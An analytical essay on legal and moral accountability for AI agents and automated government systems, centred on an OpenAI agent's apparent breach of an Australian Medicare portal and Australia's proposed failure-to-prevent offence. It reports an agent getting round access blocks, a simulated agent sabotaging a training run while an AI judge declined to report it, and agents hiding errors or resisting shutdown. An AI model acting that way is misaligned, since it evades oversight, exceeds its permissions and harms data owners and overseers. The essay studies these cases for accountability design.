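Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) cites Blaine Hattie of Sutton Laurence King Lawyers. He could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but he identified "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data" as a relevant offence.

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code defines this offence. A person commits it by causing unauthorised access to restricted data, or an unauthorised change to it, if they intend the access or change and know that it is unauthorised. Data is restricted if an access control system on the computer that holds it protects it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

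A prosecutor could probably make a case on the physical part of the offence. Under the Code, people cause access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, which might include an employee who started the agent. The defence could dispute whether a control system protected the files, though Albanese said the agent had "found a way around those blocks". The Code's computer offences also apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia, but putting someone from California on trial would still require extradition.

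The mental part is much harder to prove, because a guilty state of mind has to belong to someone a court can try, either a human being or an organisation with legal personality, such as a company. If a burglar wrote "access denied, try another route", the line would be strong evidence of knowledge. The same line in the agent's log would help to show what the software did, but there would be no legal person whose knowledge it could prove.

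For this reason, Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". The prosecutor must instead prove what the person or company deploying the agent intended and knew. He expects that to be very difficult where the agent did something its operator did not direct or foresee.

The Code attributes the conduct of a company's "employee, agent or officer" to the company, but "agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone with authority to act for another. A prosecutor could ask a court to interpret the word to include software. If the court agreed, it could attribute the software's act to OpenAI, but it would still have no state of mind to attribute.

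### When an employee's or a company's state of mind could be enough

An employee could commit the offence by using an agent as a tool. If an engineer told an agent to obtain a government's unpublished figures by any available route, knowing the government had not agreed, it would matter little that software carried out the break-in. A prosecutor might also have a case against an engineer who saw an agent get past a restriction and deliberately kept it running to collect more files. An engineer who asked only for spending figures, and learned in August what the agent had done in June, had neither the intention nor the knowledge at the time. OpenAI's account fits this last case, since the company says its models "took actions we did not intend".

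A company's liability under the Criminal Code depends on whether it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it through the company's culture, which is the closest the Code comes to convicting a company for how it was run. For this, they must show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law.

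The computing academics who publicly urged action against OpenAI made points relevant to culture, although they were not lawyers. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and argued that OpenAI could have prevented the hack simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University found it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers program such models to overcome obstacles.

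If they are right, OpenAI was careless. But carelessness alone is not enough for an offence that requires intention and knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company's culture had tolerated intrusions. The test involved looking things up online, so disconnecting the computer would have defeated the test's purpose, although OpenAI could have restricted the agent to a list of approved sites.

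The number of runs makes intent a harder question. Under the Code, a person intends a result if he or she means to bring it about or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. If one run in ten million led to a break-in, two billion runs would produce about 200. A company that knew this rate would be almost certain that some break-ins would follow, without knowing where. A prosecutor could argue that this meets the Code's test of awareness. The defence would reply that expecting some intrusion somewhere is different from intending to enter this portal, and a court might well agree.

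Knowledge also depends on timing. The Medicare entry came before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could more plausibly say in June that it had not foreseen anything like it. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, so it would find it much harder to say the same if another agent broke into a government site in 2027.

### Why no prosecution followed

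Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken". The taskforce the government set up in September was to examine this question, but government sources told ABC, the public broadcaster, that a breach seemed unlikely. By 10 November, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* was reporting that the agent had accessed the data "without breaking any current law", and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

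The Australian Federal Police gave a narrower reason in answer to a question from Kate Chaney, the member of parliament who introduced the bill on automated decisions. It said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. It saw no need for further action "at this stage", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). When journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, the government did not answer directly.

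The lack of a complaint does not show that there was no crime. Services Australia was the obvious body to complain, and in September it refused to comment on whether it would. It belongs to a government that wants AI companies to train their models in Australia, partly to gain more influence over them. There is no evidence that this affected its decision, but a private company whose website had been hacked would not have had to weigh such considerations. No independent prosecutor has tested the law in public.

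### OpenAI before parliament

On 6 October a joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). A separate Senate inquiry had also asked Altman in writing to attend (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). In practice, an Australian committee can do little to compel a chief executive who stays in the United States.

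Kwon conceded that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

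The hearing met much of Bovens' definition of accountability. A senior representative explained the company's conduct to a forum that could question him, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But the committee could not impose a penalty, and the only immediate consequence was bad publicity.

The committee also had little means of checking what OpenAI and Anthropic told it. Both companies may be entirely right, but the committee had to rely on their searches. Kwon promised faster notification and extra monitoring during training. He said OpenAI was reviewing tests going back to November 2025 and had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. OpenAI says its wider review costs more than US$500,000 a day and uses its own AI models to help examine about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised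 contact with Australian government systems and found none.

Asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write its email to Services Australia, Kwon said he did not think so but would check. Days later, Guardian Australia reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, although people had checked the final version. Kwon's error shows why a committee needs records as well as testimony from a witness who was probably not involved, though it did not change who was responsible for the email.

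### The proposals of November 2026

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review of the incident. The full report was still unpublished, and journalists could not study the recommendations before questioning Albanese, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

Ministers want to put new duties on "frontier" AI companies, those that build the most advanced models, through a law on AI standards. iTnews quotes their joint statement, which proposes a new safety regulator with power to enforce "significant penalties". The regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying the Guardian, lists six duties under consideration:

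- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents to the government quickly
- allow independent evaluation of models
- publish a safety framework
- respond to changes in standards and rules

None of this is law. *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, which relays a Reuters report, says some of the recommendations need more work before they can become legal duties. The government expected to publish details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce a bill in 2027. There is reason for caution about these plans, because the law on automated decisions proposed after Robodebt still has no draft.

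Most recently, the joint select committee made 46 recommendations in its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 2 December, stresses that they do not change current law either. The committee supports clear reporting deadlines and independent auditing, and wants someone to be accountable for work that AI agents do in place of people or companies.

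### Reporting and independent evaluation

The government has not said how long companies would have to report an incident. If the limit had been 72 hours from OpenAI's record of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can report only what it has found. A reporting duty on its own could discourage companies from searching their records. It would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run.

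Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The committee would go further and stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports about possible unauthorised activity to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently. This encourages candour, but it has the same drawback as the compelled answers in the Robodebt investigation. If a regulator can't use a company's own report to penalise it, the regulator needs other evidence, and in the Medicare case there might not have been any.

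Independent evaluators could supply some of that evidence. The committee envisages placing them inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to systems and activities, and suggests that companies training models abroad could use an international network of safety institutes. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records in June would not have had to wait for an email in September. But a small team cannot read billions of runs, so evaluators would also have to rely on software to select which ones they read, and would need to check how much it missed.

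The government is also looking at its own failures. It plans to clarify when agencies must escalate reports of security incidents. The Home Affairs department has ordered a government-wide search for weakly configured systems, due by March 2027.

### A failure-to-prevent offence

The review asked the Attorney-General's Department, the Home Affairs department and the police to consider two changes to criminal law. One would create criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new safety rules. The other would create an offence of failing to prevent harm, similar to the one Australian law already has for foreign bribery. According to UA.News, the offence could apply to a company that developed an AI model that carried out harmful acts, if the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

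For such an offence, the prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty mind. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The prosecutor would have to prove what the agent did, and the court would then consider what precautions the developer had taken. In the Medicare case, it could ask why a model without the usual safeguards had open access to the internet, and why nobody reviewed its actions for weeks.

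The hardest part of the drafting is defining "reasonable". If the standard is too strict, a developer with careful controls could be convicted over one intrusion in billions of runs. If it only requires a company to follow common industry practice, a whole industry with weak controls would meet it. Edison notes that the government has not yet decided what level of knowledge or negligence to require. The government will also have to decide who is responsible when one company builds a model and another gives it a task and a password.

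The drafters must also define harm. Albanese described the Medicare incident as minor, and the agent apparently took no personal data, so an offence limited to serious harm might not have covered the incident that prompted it. If the offence covered any unauthorised entry, prosecutors could act before an agent reached something more sensitive.

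## Why limits are harder to enforce on a machine than on an official

Limits on officials rely partly on the threat of punishment. An official who exceeds her powers may lose her job, and she usually knows this before she acts. No court can punish an AI agent, which has no salary, office or liberty to lose, so Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence would punish a company. The consequences of a machine's failures fall on the people around it, who may have been unable to predict what it would do or may each have contributed only a little. Investigators may then find nobody to blame, or blame whoever was closest to the machine.

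This argument applies better to AI agents than to the simpler programs behind Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal. It also omits some controls that can be used on software but not on a person.

### Consequences that fall on other people

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, calls this difference between people and machines "accountability asymmetry" in his August 2026 paper *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. He is mainly concerned with agents that help run scientific computers and may change settings or submit jobs.

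His example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The quickest fix may be to loosen the simulation's accuracy settings or switch off the diagnostic that reveals the fault. Either step would complete the task but hide a scientific error. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but would have to consider what happens if colleagues find out. Developers can train an agent to avoid such shortcuts, but it has no career that discovery could damage. In a benefits agency, an agent told to clear a backlog might similarly close every file with a missing document.

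A more intelligent system would not necessarily remove the difference. A model might correctly predict that hiding an error will lead to an inquiry and still have nothing to lose from the inquiry. Developers could try to give it a stake, such as a strong preference for staying in operation, but DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Deterrence has the same drawback with people, who hide mistakes to protect their careers, but deliberately building that motive into software would be reckless.

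Comparing officials with machines can make officials look better controlled than they are. No individual official paid towards the Robodebt compensation, and those who had left the public service escaped disciplinary penalties. DeBardeleben accepts that the pressure on people is often weak and sometimes unfair, but argues that it exists before the decision, when it can still affect what the person does.

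One objection is that the law already deals with machines that cannot be punished. If an aircraft's autopilot is at fault, for example, regulators and courts can hold the airline and the manufacturer accountable. DeBardeleben agrees that organisations should answer for their systems, but adds that liability influences an agent only through what the organisation does beforehand, such as limiting the agent's access or requiring approval for risky steps. If the organisation takes no such precautions, liability can only compensate the victims after the act.

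The threat of liability is weaker for public agencies than for companies. A company that pays damages has less money for its owners, who may replace its managers. When one part of the Dutch government fined another over the use of nationality data, the money stayed within the state.

### Tests, logs and withdrawal

Governments can test software in ways they can't test an official. An agency could give a program 10,000 invented benefit claims, submit them again with only the applicants' nationality changed, and count how many results differ. An official who received the same files twice would remember some of them, and would probably take more care while somebody was watching. Such a test would probably have exposed the effect of nationality in the Dutch risk model before it scored any families.

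Software can also leave better records than people do. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 book chapter on military ethics, Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. An AI system can record the information it used and the options it rejected, often more objectively than a person would. Filler distinguishes this traceability from accountability. A log may help establish how a program reached its result, but a person must still answer for using the program.

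Correction can be faster too. A corrected program can treat every later applicant properly, whereas retraining a prejudiced caseworker helps only the people whose files that caseworker handles. An agency can also withdraw a program from all its offices at once, without a disciplinary hearing.

For AI agents, DeBardeleben recommends narrow permissions, logs that nobody can alter, and an external way to stop the agent. He also prefers reversible actions. A missile strike is irreversible, but an agency can restore a benefit that an agent wrongly suspended if it notices the mistake before the family loses its home.

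He also argues that the process proposing an action should not be the only one checking it. A second AI model may be a poor check if it resembles the first. DeBardeleben describes simulated tests by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A useful reviewer needs different information or a different task, preferably both.

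These controls give an institution more power over software than it has over its staff, but somebody still has to use that power. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected Robodebt's calculation, so no sophisticated test was needed to find the fault, yet the program went on raising debts. A program is also much harder to withdraw once the agency has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

### Blame when nobody foresaw the act

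In ordinary moral judgement, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can create situations in which nobody meets these conditions.

If someone uses a candle normally and burns down the house, that person is responsible, because everyone understands what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine complicates this division between user and manufacturer because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory.

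Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The building's owner did not control the lift's choice, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued similarly in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, its programmer and its commander may both lack the control that would make blame fair, and punishing the weapon would make no sense.

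The argument is persuasive about single events but much less so about the decision to put the machine into use. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. That concession can go further. Even though the manufacturer cannot predict who will be stranded, it knows that the system learns through mistakes, so it could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anybody who has waited five minutes. Leaving out that rule is an ordinary design decision that somebody can be asked to justify.

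The same reasoning applies to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to DeBardeleben, no human directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators reconstructed. But OpenAI had instructed the system to attempt advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the task OpenAI had given it.

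Most failures in the earlier cases did not depend on unpredictable learning. Robodebt, for example, divided annual income by 26 every time. The Medicare portal case comes closest to Matthias's problem, because OpenAI apparently did not foresee that its agent would enter that site. Even in that case, people had chosen to run the agent without the usual safeguards.

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create such a gap, since moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technological entities. Practices do change, and the law has long held companies responsible even though they cannot be imprisoned. But a company can pay compensation, unlike a program. Even if Tigard is right about morality, a wrongly accused parent may still have nobody who will explain the accusation or return the money.

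Other philosophers find some responsibility gaps tolerable. Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as feasible. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about what counts as reasonable care with AI.

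*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who need it equally. Letting a machine choose might spare a doctor guilt over a decision with no right answer. This is a humane argument for rare cases but a poor model for government. Most decisions about tax or benefits do have a right answer, and even the hospital still owes the patient it turns away an account of how it decided to use the machine.

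Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has concentrated too narrowly on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which the following examples illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | An AI agent enters a government portal that nobody told it to enter |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to one another | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that software suggested |
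| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision to a forum | Dutch officials cannot see why a family received a high risk score |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | Some staff planning the Minab strike assume that software will flag old intelligence |

Only the culpability gap corresponds to Matthias's problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating the gaps separately. Software that explained its risk scores would help a Dutch official answer a parent's question, but it would not give the parent a court willing to overturn an unfair debt. Making a developer pay for harm without proof of fault would compensate victims, but the developer might pay without explaining anything.

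One proposal, called "meaningful human control", is to design the people, institutions and software together, so that the combined system responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in charge. This is a sensible aim, but an agency would still need to turn it into something a court could check, such as a rule that a named official must be able to explain and reverse each refusal.

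### Many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" in 1980, and Bovens describes it in large organisations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes the problem worse by adding software suppliers, data analysts and other agencies whose records the system uses. A citizen who finds a mistake may not know which of them to approach.

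Small errors can also add up even when every organisation meets its target. Suppose five organisations each add information to a benefits file, and each gets 2% of its entries wrong. If their errors are independent, almost one file in ten will contain a mistake (1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%). Prosecuting any of the organisations would be unfair. The remedy is to make one office responsible for the accuracy of the finished file and give it the power to send bad data back.

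The same problem affects investigations of possible war crimes. Boulanin and Bo (2023) note in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* that states already agree that machines cannot be held accountable for violations of the laws of war. They ask how the people responsible would be held to account in practice. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary by their institute, SIPRI, this question had received little attention in the policy debate.

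In Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026), Vincent Boulanin says the law still applies when an AI system is involved, but violations become harder to trace for four reasons. Lawyers disagree about how some of the rules apply to autonomous weapons, and the systems' unpredictability adds to existing disputes about responsibility. Many people help develop and use the systems, whose opacity makes it hard to connect an incident with a particular person's conduct. Logs might help, but Boulanin cautions that nobody yet understands well how they would work in practice. Investigators would need access to the logs, proof that nobody had altered them, and a legal way to connect an entry with someone's duty.

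Filler places more of the blame on institutions, arguing that any accountability gap created by AI results from a deliberate or negligent choice, because institutions can decide who answers for what. Developers should answer for the limitations they could foresee and operators for judging the situation in front of them. Commanders remain responsible for authorising the system's use, and states for the rules that govern it. Filler also argues that a commander should not use a system whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict in the relevant conditions, which would rule out many of Matthias's cases.

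The Minab case supports much of this. The Pentagon chose to cut its civilian-harm teams, and better software would not have reversed that decision. But an institution can benefit from leaving responsibility unclear, because then nobody has to resign. If the people who could clarify who is responsible would themselves be held accountable for the next failure, they need pressure from a court or legislature to do it.

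### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system's reputation, and often the people who designed or bought it.

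A benefits officer who must approve 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can examine 24 files and must approve the other 96 largely on trust. When one of those 96 turns out to be wrong, the record shows her name and the time she clicked "approve", but not the manager who set the target of 120. A disciplinary panel that looks only at that record will conclude that she was careless.

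Filler describes a similar danger in war, where commanders may become "liability-bearing bottlenecks" and operators may be unable to intervene in practice. Senior leaders can claim that they knew too little about the system to be responsible. In a February 2026 article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Nicholas Carroll argues that keeping a human in the loop preserves a formal line of accountability even when that person does not exercise meaningful oversight.

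The earlier cases contain few clear examples of a junior employee taking the blame. After Robodebt, the published findings named senior officials, and the Dutch cabinet accepted collective responsibility. But junior employees could still be blamed. Australia's aged care assessors, for instance, have to deliver funding results they cannot change, and an angry family is more likely to meet the assessor than the person who wrote the formula.

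Filler argues that responsibility should follow authority. A US Navy captain can lose her command if her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep. Although she was not in control at the time, she had trained the crew, decided who would stand watch, and could have ordered them to wake her. The benefits officer has no comparable power over the program or her quota. Removing someone from a post also requires less proof of personal guilt than imprisoning them, so a government can impose consequences for running a system badly without claiming that anyone intended the harm.

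### Experiments on people who review machines

Many governments rely on a human reviewer to keep automated decisions under control. Researchers have tested how well people do this job by giving them advice from a program and observing whether they follow it. Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias leads them to accept bad advice, or to miss a problem because the program gave no warning, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice.

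Deferring to an automated system and overriding it can both cause deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems contributed to three deaths. An automated aid made an error, and established practice favoured the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the opposite example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

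Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario with help from a decision aid. The researchers varied whether the aid was a human or an AI system, and whether they described it as highly competent or less so. They also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

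People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how much people trusted AI, how difficult the task was and how the aid was described.

If a little knowledge makes people overconfident, a one-hour training course could make an agency's reviewers worse. The experiment does not establish this, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to learn about AI. Participants who already knew a lot may have differed in other ways, such as education or caution. To test its own course, an agency would need to compare trained and untrained staff on the same files.

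Kahn and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 (44.6%) completed the survey. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust and distrust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from the earlier nine-country survey.

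This is encouraging evidence against the assumption that soldiers will defer to any machine. The researchers suggest that the cadets' training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The difference may also be due to timing, because the public survey was at least two years older, and by 2025 many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The cadets were also answering a short voluntary survey, under no pressure from a superior to produce hundreds of targets by morning.

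Evidence from public administration is also mixed. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find that people followed the algorithm more. One sample consisted of civil servants, who took part after the childcare benefits scandal had given them good reason to be wary of algorithms.

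None of these experiments tested reviewers with a current AI model, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. An aircraft identification without an explanation contains little that could persuade a reviewer, so the results may understate the problem for officials who now receive drafted decisions.

Working conditions probably matter at least as much as the reviewer's character. According to research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on a program's advice. Expecting to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. Holding reviewers accountable can therefore improve how they use a machine that cannot itself be held accountable, provided they have enough time to check its advice.

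Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate program than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules mandating human oversight can do harm. People often cannot provide the required oversight, but governments can still cite the human reviewer to justify using a flawed system, and avoid asking whether they should use it at all.

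The experiments partly support the first half of this argument. They show that some people rely on machines too much, especially those with limited knowledge of AI. But they do not show that oversight always fails. The West Point cadets did better than the public, and the Dutch civil servants did not simply defer to the algorithm. A rule requiring trained reviewers with enough time would be more useful than one requiring only a signature.

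None of the experiments tested the second half of the claim, that oversight rules make flawed systems more acceptable. Researchers could test it directly by describing the same error-prone program to two groups of officials, telling only one group that a human would review its results, and comparing how many in each group approved it. The cases offer some indirect support. After the Minab strike, the US commander stressed that humans retain the final authority over targets. That may have been true, but it left open whether anyone had checked what the building was.

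Filler and Green agree on this point. Filler writes that requiring a human in the loop is meaningless if the person's judgement amounts to procedural approval. He wants commanders to understand when a system is reliable, and to set firm limits on it, before they may use it. Green similarly wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

An agency could collect that evidence fairly cheaply. It could mix 200 recommendations known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work, and block them from taking effect. Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of them, or 30%. If the program gets 5% of 10,000 real cases wrong, reviewers would miss about 350 of those 500 errors at that rate. An agency with those figures could no longer honestly tell parliament that human review makes the program safe. It would have to improve the program, stop using it, or give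 reviewers more time. An outside auditor should choose the planted errors, because the agency could make them easy to spot.

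## How other liability and oversight regimes make someone answer

Evidence that reviewers miss most of a program's errors changes little unless someone is required to act on it. Several areas of law hold a person or organization responsible for someone else's acts. Command responsibility does this for war crimes, but it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which software cannot do. Civil, corporate and regulatory law often require less proof of personal guilt.

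### Employers' vicarious liability

If a council employee carelessly drives a council van into a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the council. The council must pay even if it trained the driver well and serviced the van on time. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. In English law, the claimant must show that the driver was an employee, or something close to one, and committed a legal wrong closely connected with the work. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 applies the same principle to central government.

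In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He leaked the data to pursue a grudge against the company, so he was not doing his job at the time.

Claimants routinely rely on vicarious liability, and insurers settle most claims. The employer usually holds the evidence, but a court can order it to disclose relevant documents. An employer found liable pays damages, which come from public money if it is a public body.

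The rule is hard to apply to a program, because a program is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong for which its owner could be liable. The ordinary rule still applies if an official chose or ran the program carelessly. For other cases, a legislature would have to make the agency liable whenever it would have been liable for an employee who did the same thing. Such a law could be drafted, since Australia already treats a computer's benefit decision as the Secretary's own. The agency could not then avoid paying by showing that it had bought the software carefully. It would also struggle to use the Morrisons defence, since an AI agent that strays from its task is not pursuing a private grudge.

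### Failure-to-prevent offences

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any director knew. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery, which puts the burden on the party that holds the evidence. Parliament created similar offences for helping others evade tax in 2017 and for fraud in 2023. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations and came into force in September 2025.

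Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, discovered bribes and reported them to the police. It argued at trial that a small firm with ordinary financial controls did not need an elaborate anti-bribery programme. The jury convicted it in 2018. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty.

Trials are rare, and large companies usually negotiate. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million to resolve a case that included failure to prevent bribery. The Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation of individuals two years later without charging anyone.

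These offences require an associated person to have committed the underlying crime, with the necessary state of mind. An AI agent cannot do that, so Australia's proposed offence is based on the harm instead. A fine on a government department would also stay within the state, as the Dutch fines did, and British criminal statutes do not normally bind the Crown unless Parliament provides for it. The burden of proof would be more useful to copy than the fine. A tribunal could require an agency to prove it had tested its program properly, and cancel the decision if the agency could not.

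### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map of how those responsibilities fit together. The regime has covered most other financial firms since 2019. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

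One of the few penalties concerned a software failure at the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the same banking group. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the outsourcing. He had relied on Sabis's assurances that it was ready without adequately checking them.

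Regulators have fined few managers, and the regime's supporters argue that its main effect is to make managers demand evidence before approving a project. That effect is plausible but hard to measure. The firm holds most of the evidence, and regulators can require it to hand over documents.

Governments could copy much of this quite easily. An agency would name one official for each program, record what that official controls, and require a written handover when somebody new took over. That record would have made it harder for the two departments behind Robodebt to leave the legal question to each other. Regulators can also penalise managers who have left, as they did with Abarca, whereas retired Robodebt officials escaped discipline. But an outside body would have to police the records, because naming an official would achieve little if the agency could rewrite its record after a failure.

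### Air accident investigation

Under the international rules for civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame, and prosecutors and courts work separately. In the United States, claimants may not use the accident board's report as evidence in a damages suit. This separation encourages crews and manufacturers to speak candidly. Investigations are routine, and airliners must carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sounds.

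The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Flight data recorders showed that in both crashes a program had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and Boeing redesigned the software. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. A jury acquitted the only individual prosecutors took to trial, a former Boeing pilot who had dealt with the regulator. The flight data therefore gave a much clearer account of what the software did than the court cases gave of who was to blame.

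An equivalent recorder for a benefits program would store the data it received, the version of the rules, the result, and which documents the reviewer opened. Independent investigators could seize these records, whereas the Pentagon investigated itself after the Minab strike and has not released the report. The records would also need to last for years, since people may learn of an error long after it happened. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit recorder stored only two hours of sound, so it had overwritten the sounds of the accident before anyone saved them.

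Benefits errors are also easier to miss than plane crashes, because a family that receives a wrong demand may just pay it. A benefits investigation would therefore need a different trigger, such as tribunals overturning 20 of the first 100 decisions appealed.

### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

In a damages suit, the person who was harmed controls the case. In Michigan, thousands of people sued over a program that had wrongly accused them of unemployment fraud. The state eventually paid some of them, but the federal claims against its officials failed.

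Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency hired private companies to help build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began operating in October 2013. When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to return it, or choosing certain multiple-choice answers, led to a finding of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so the program was treating a failure to reply as evidence of that intention.

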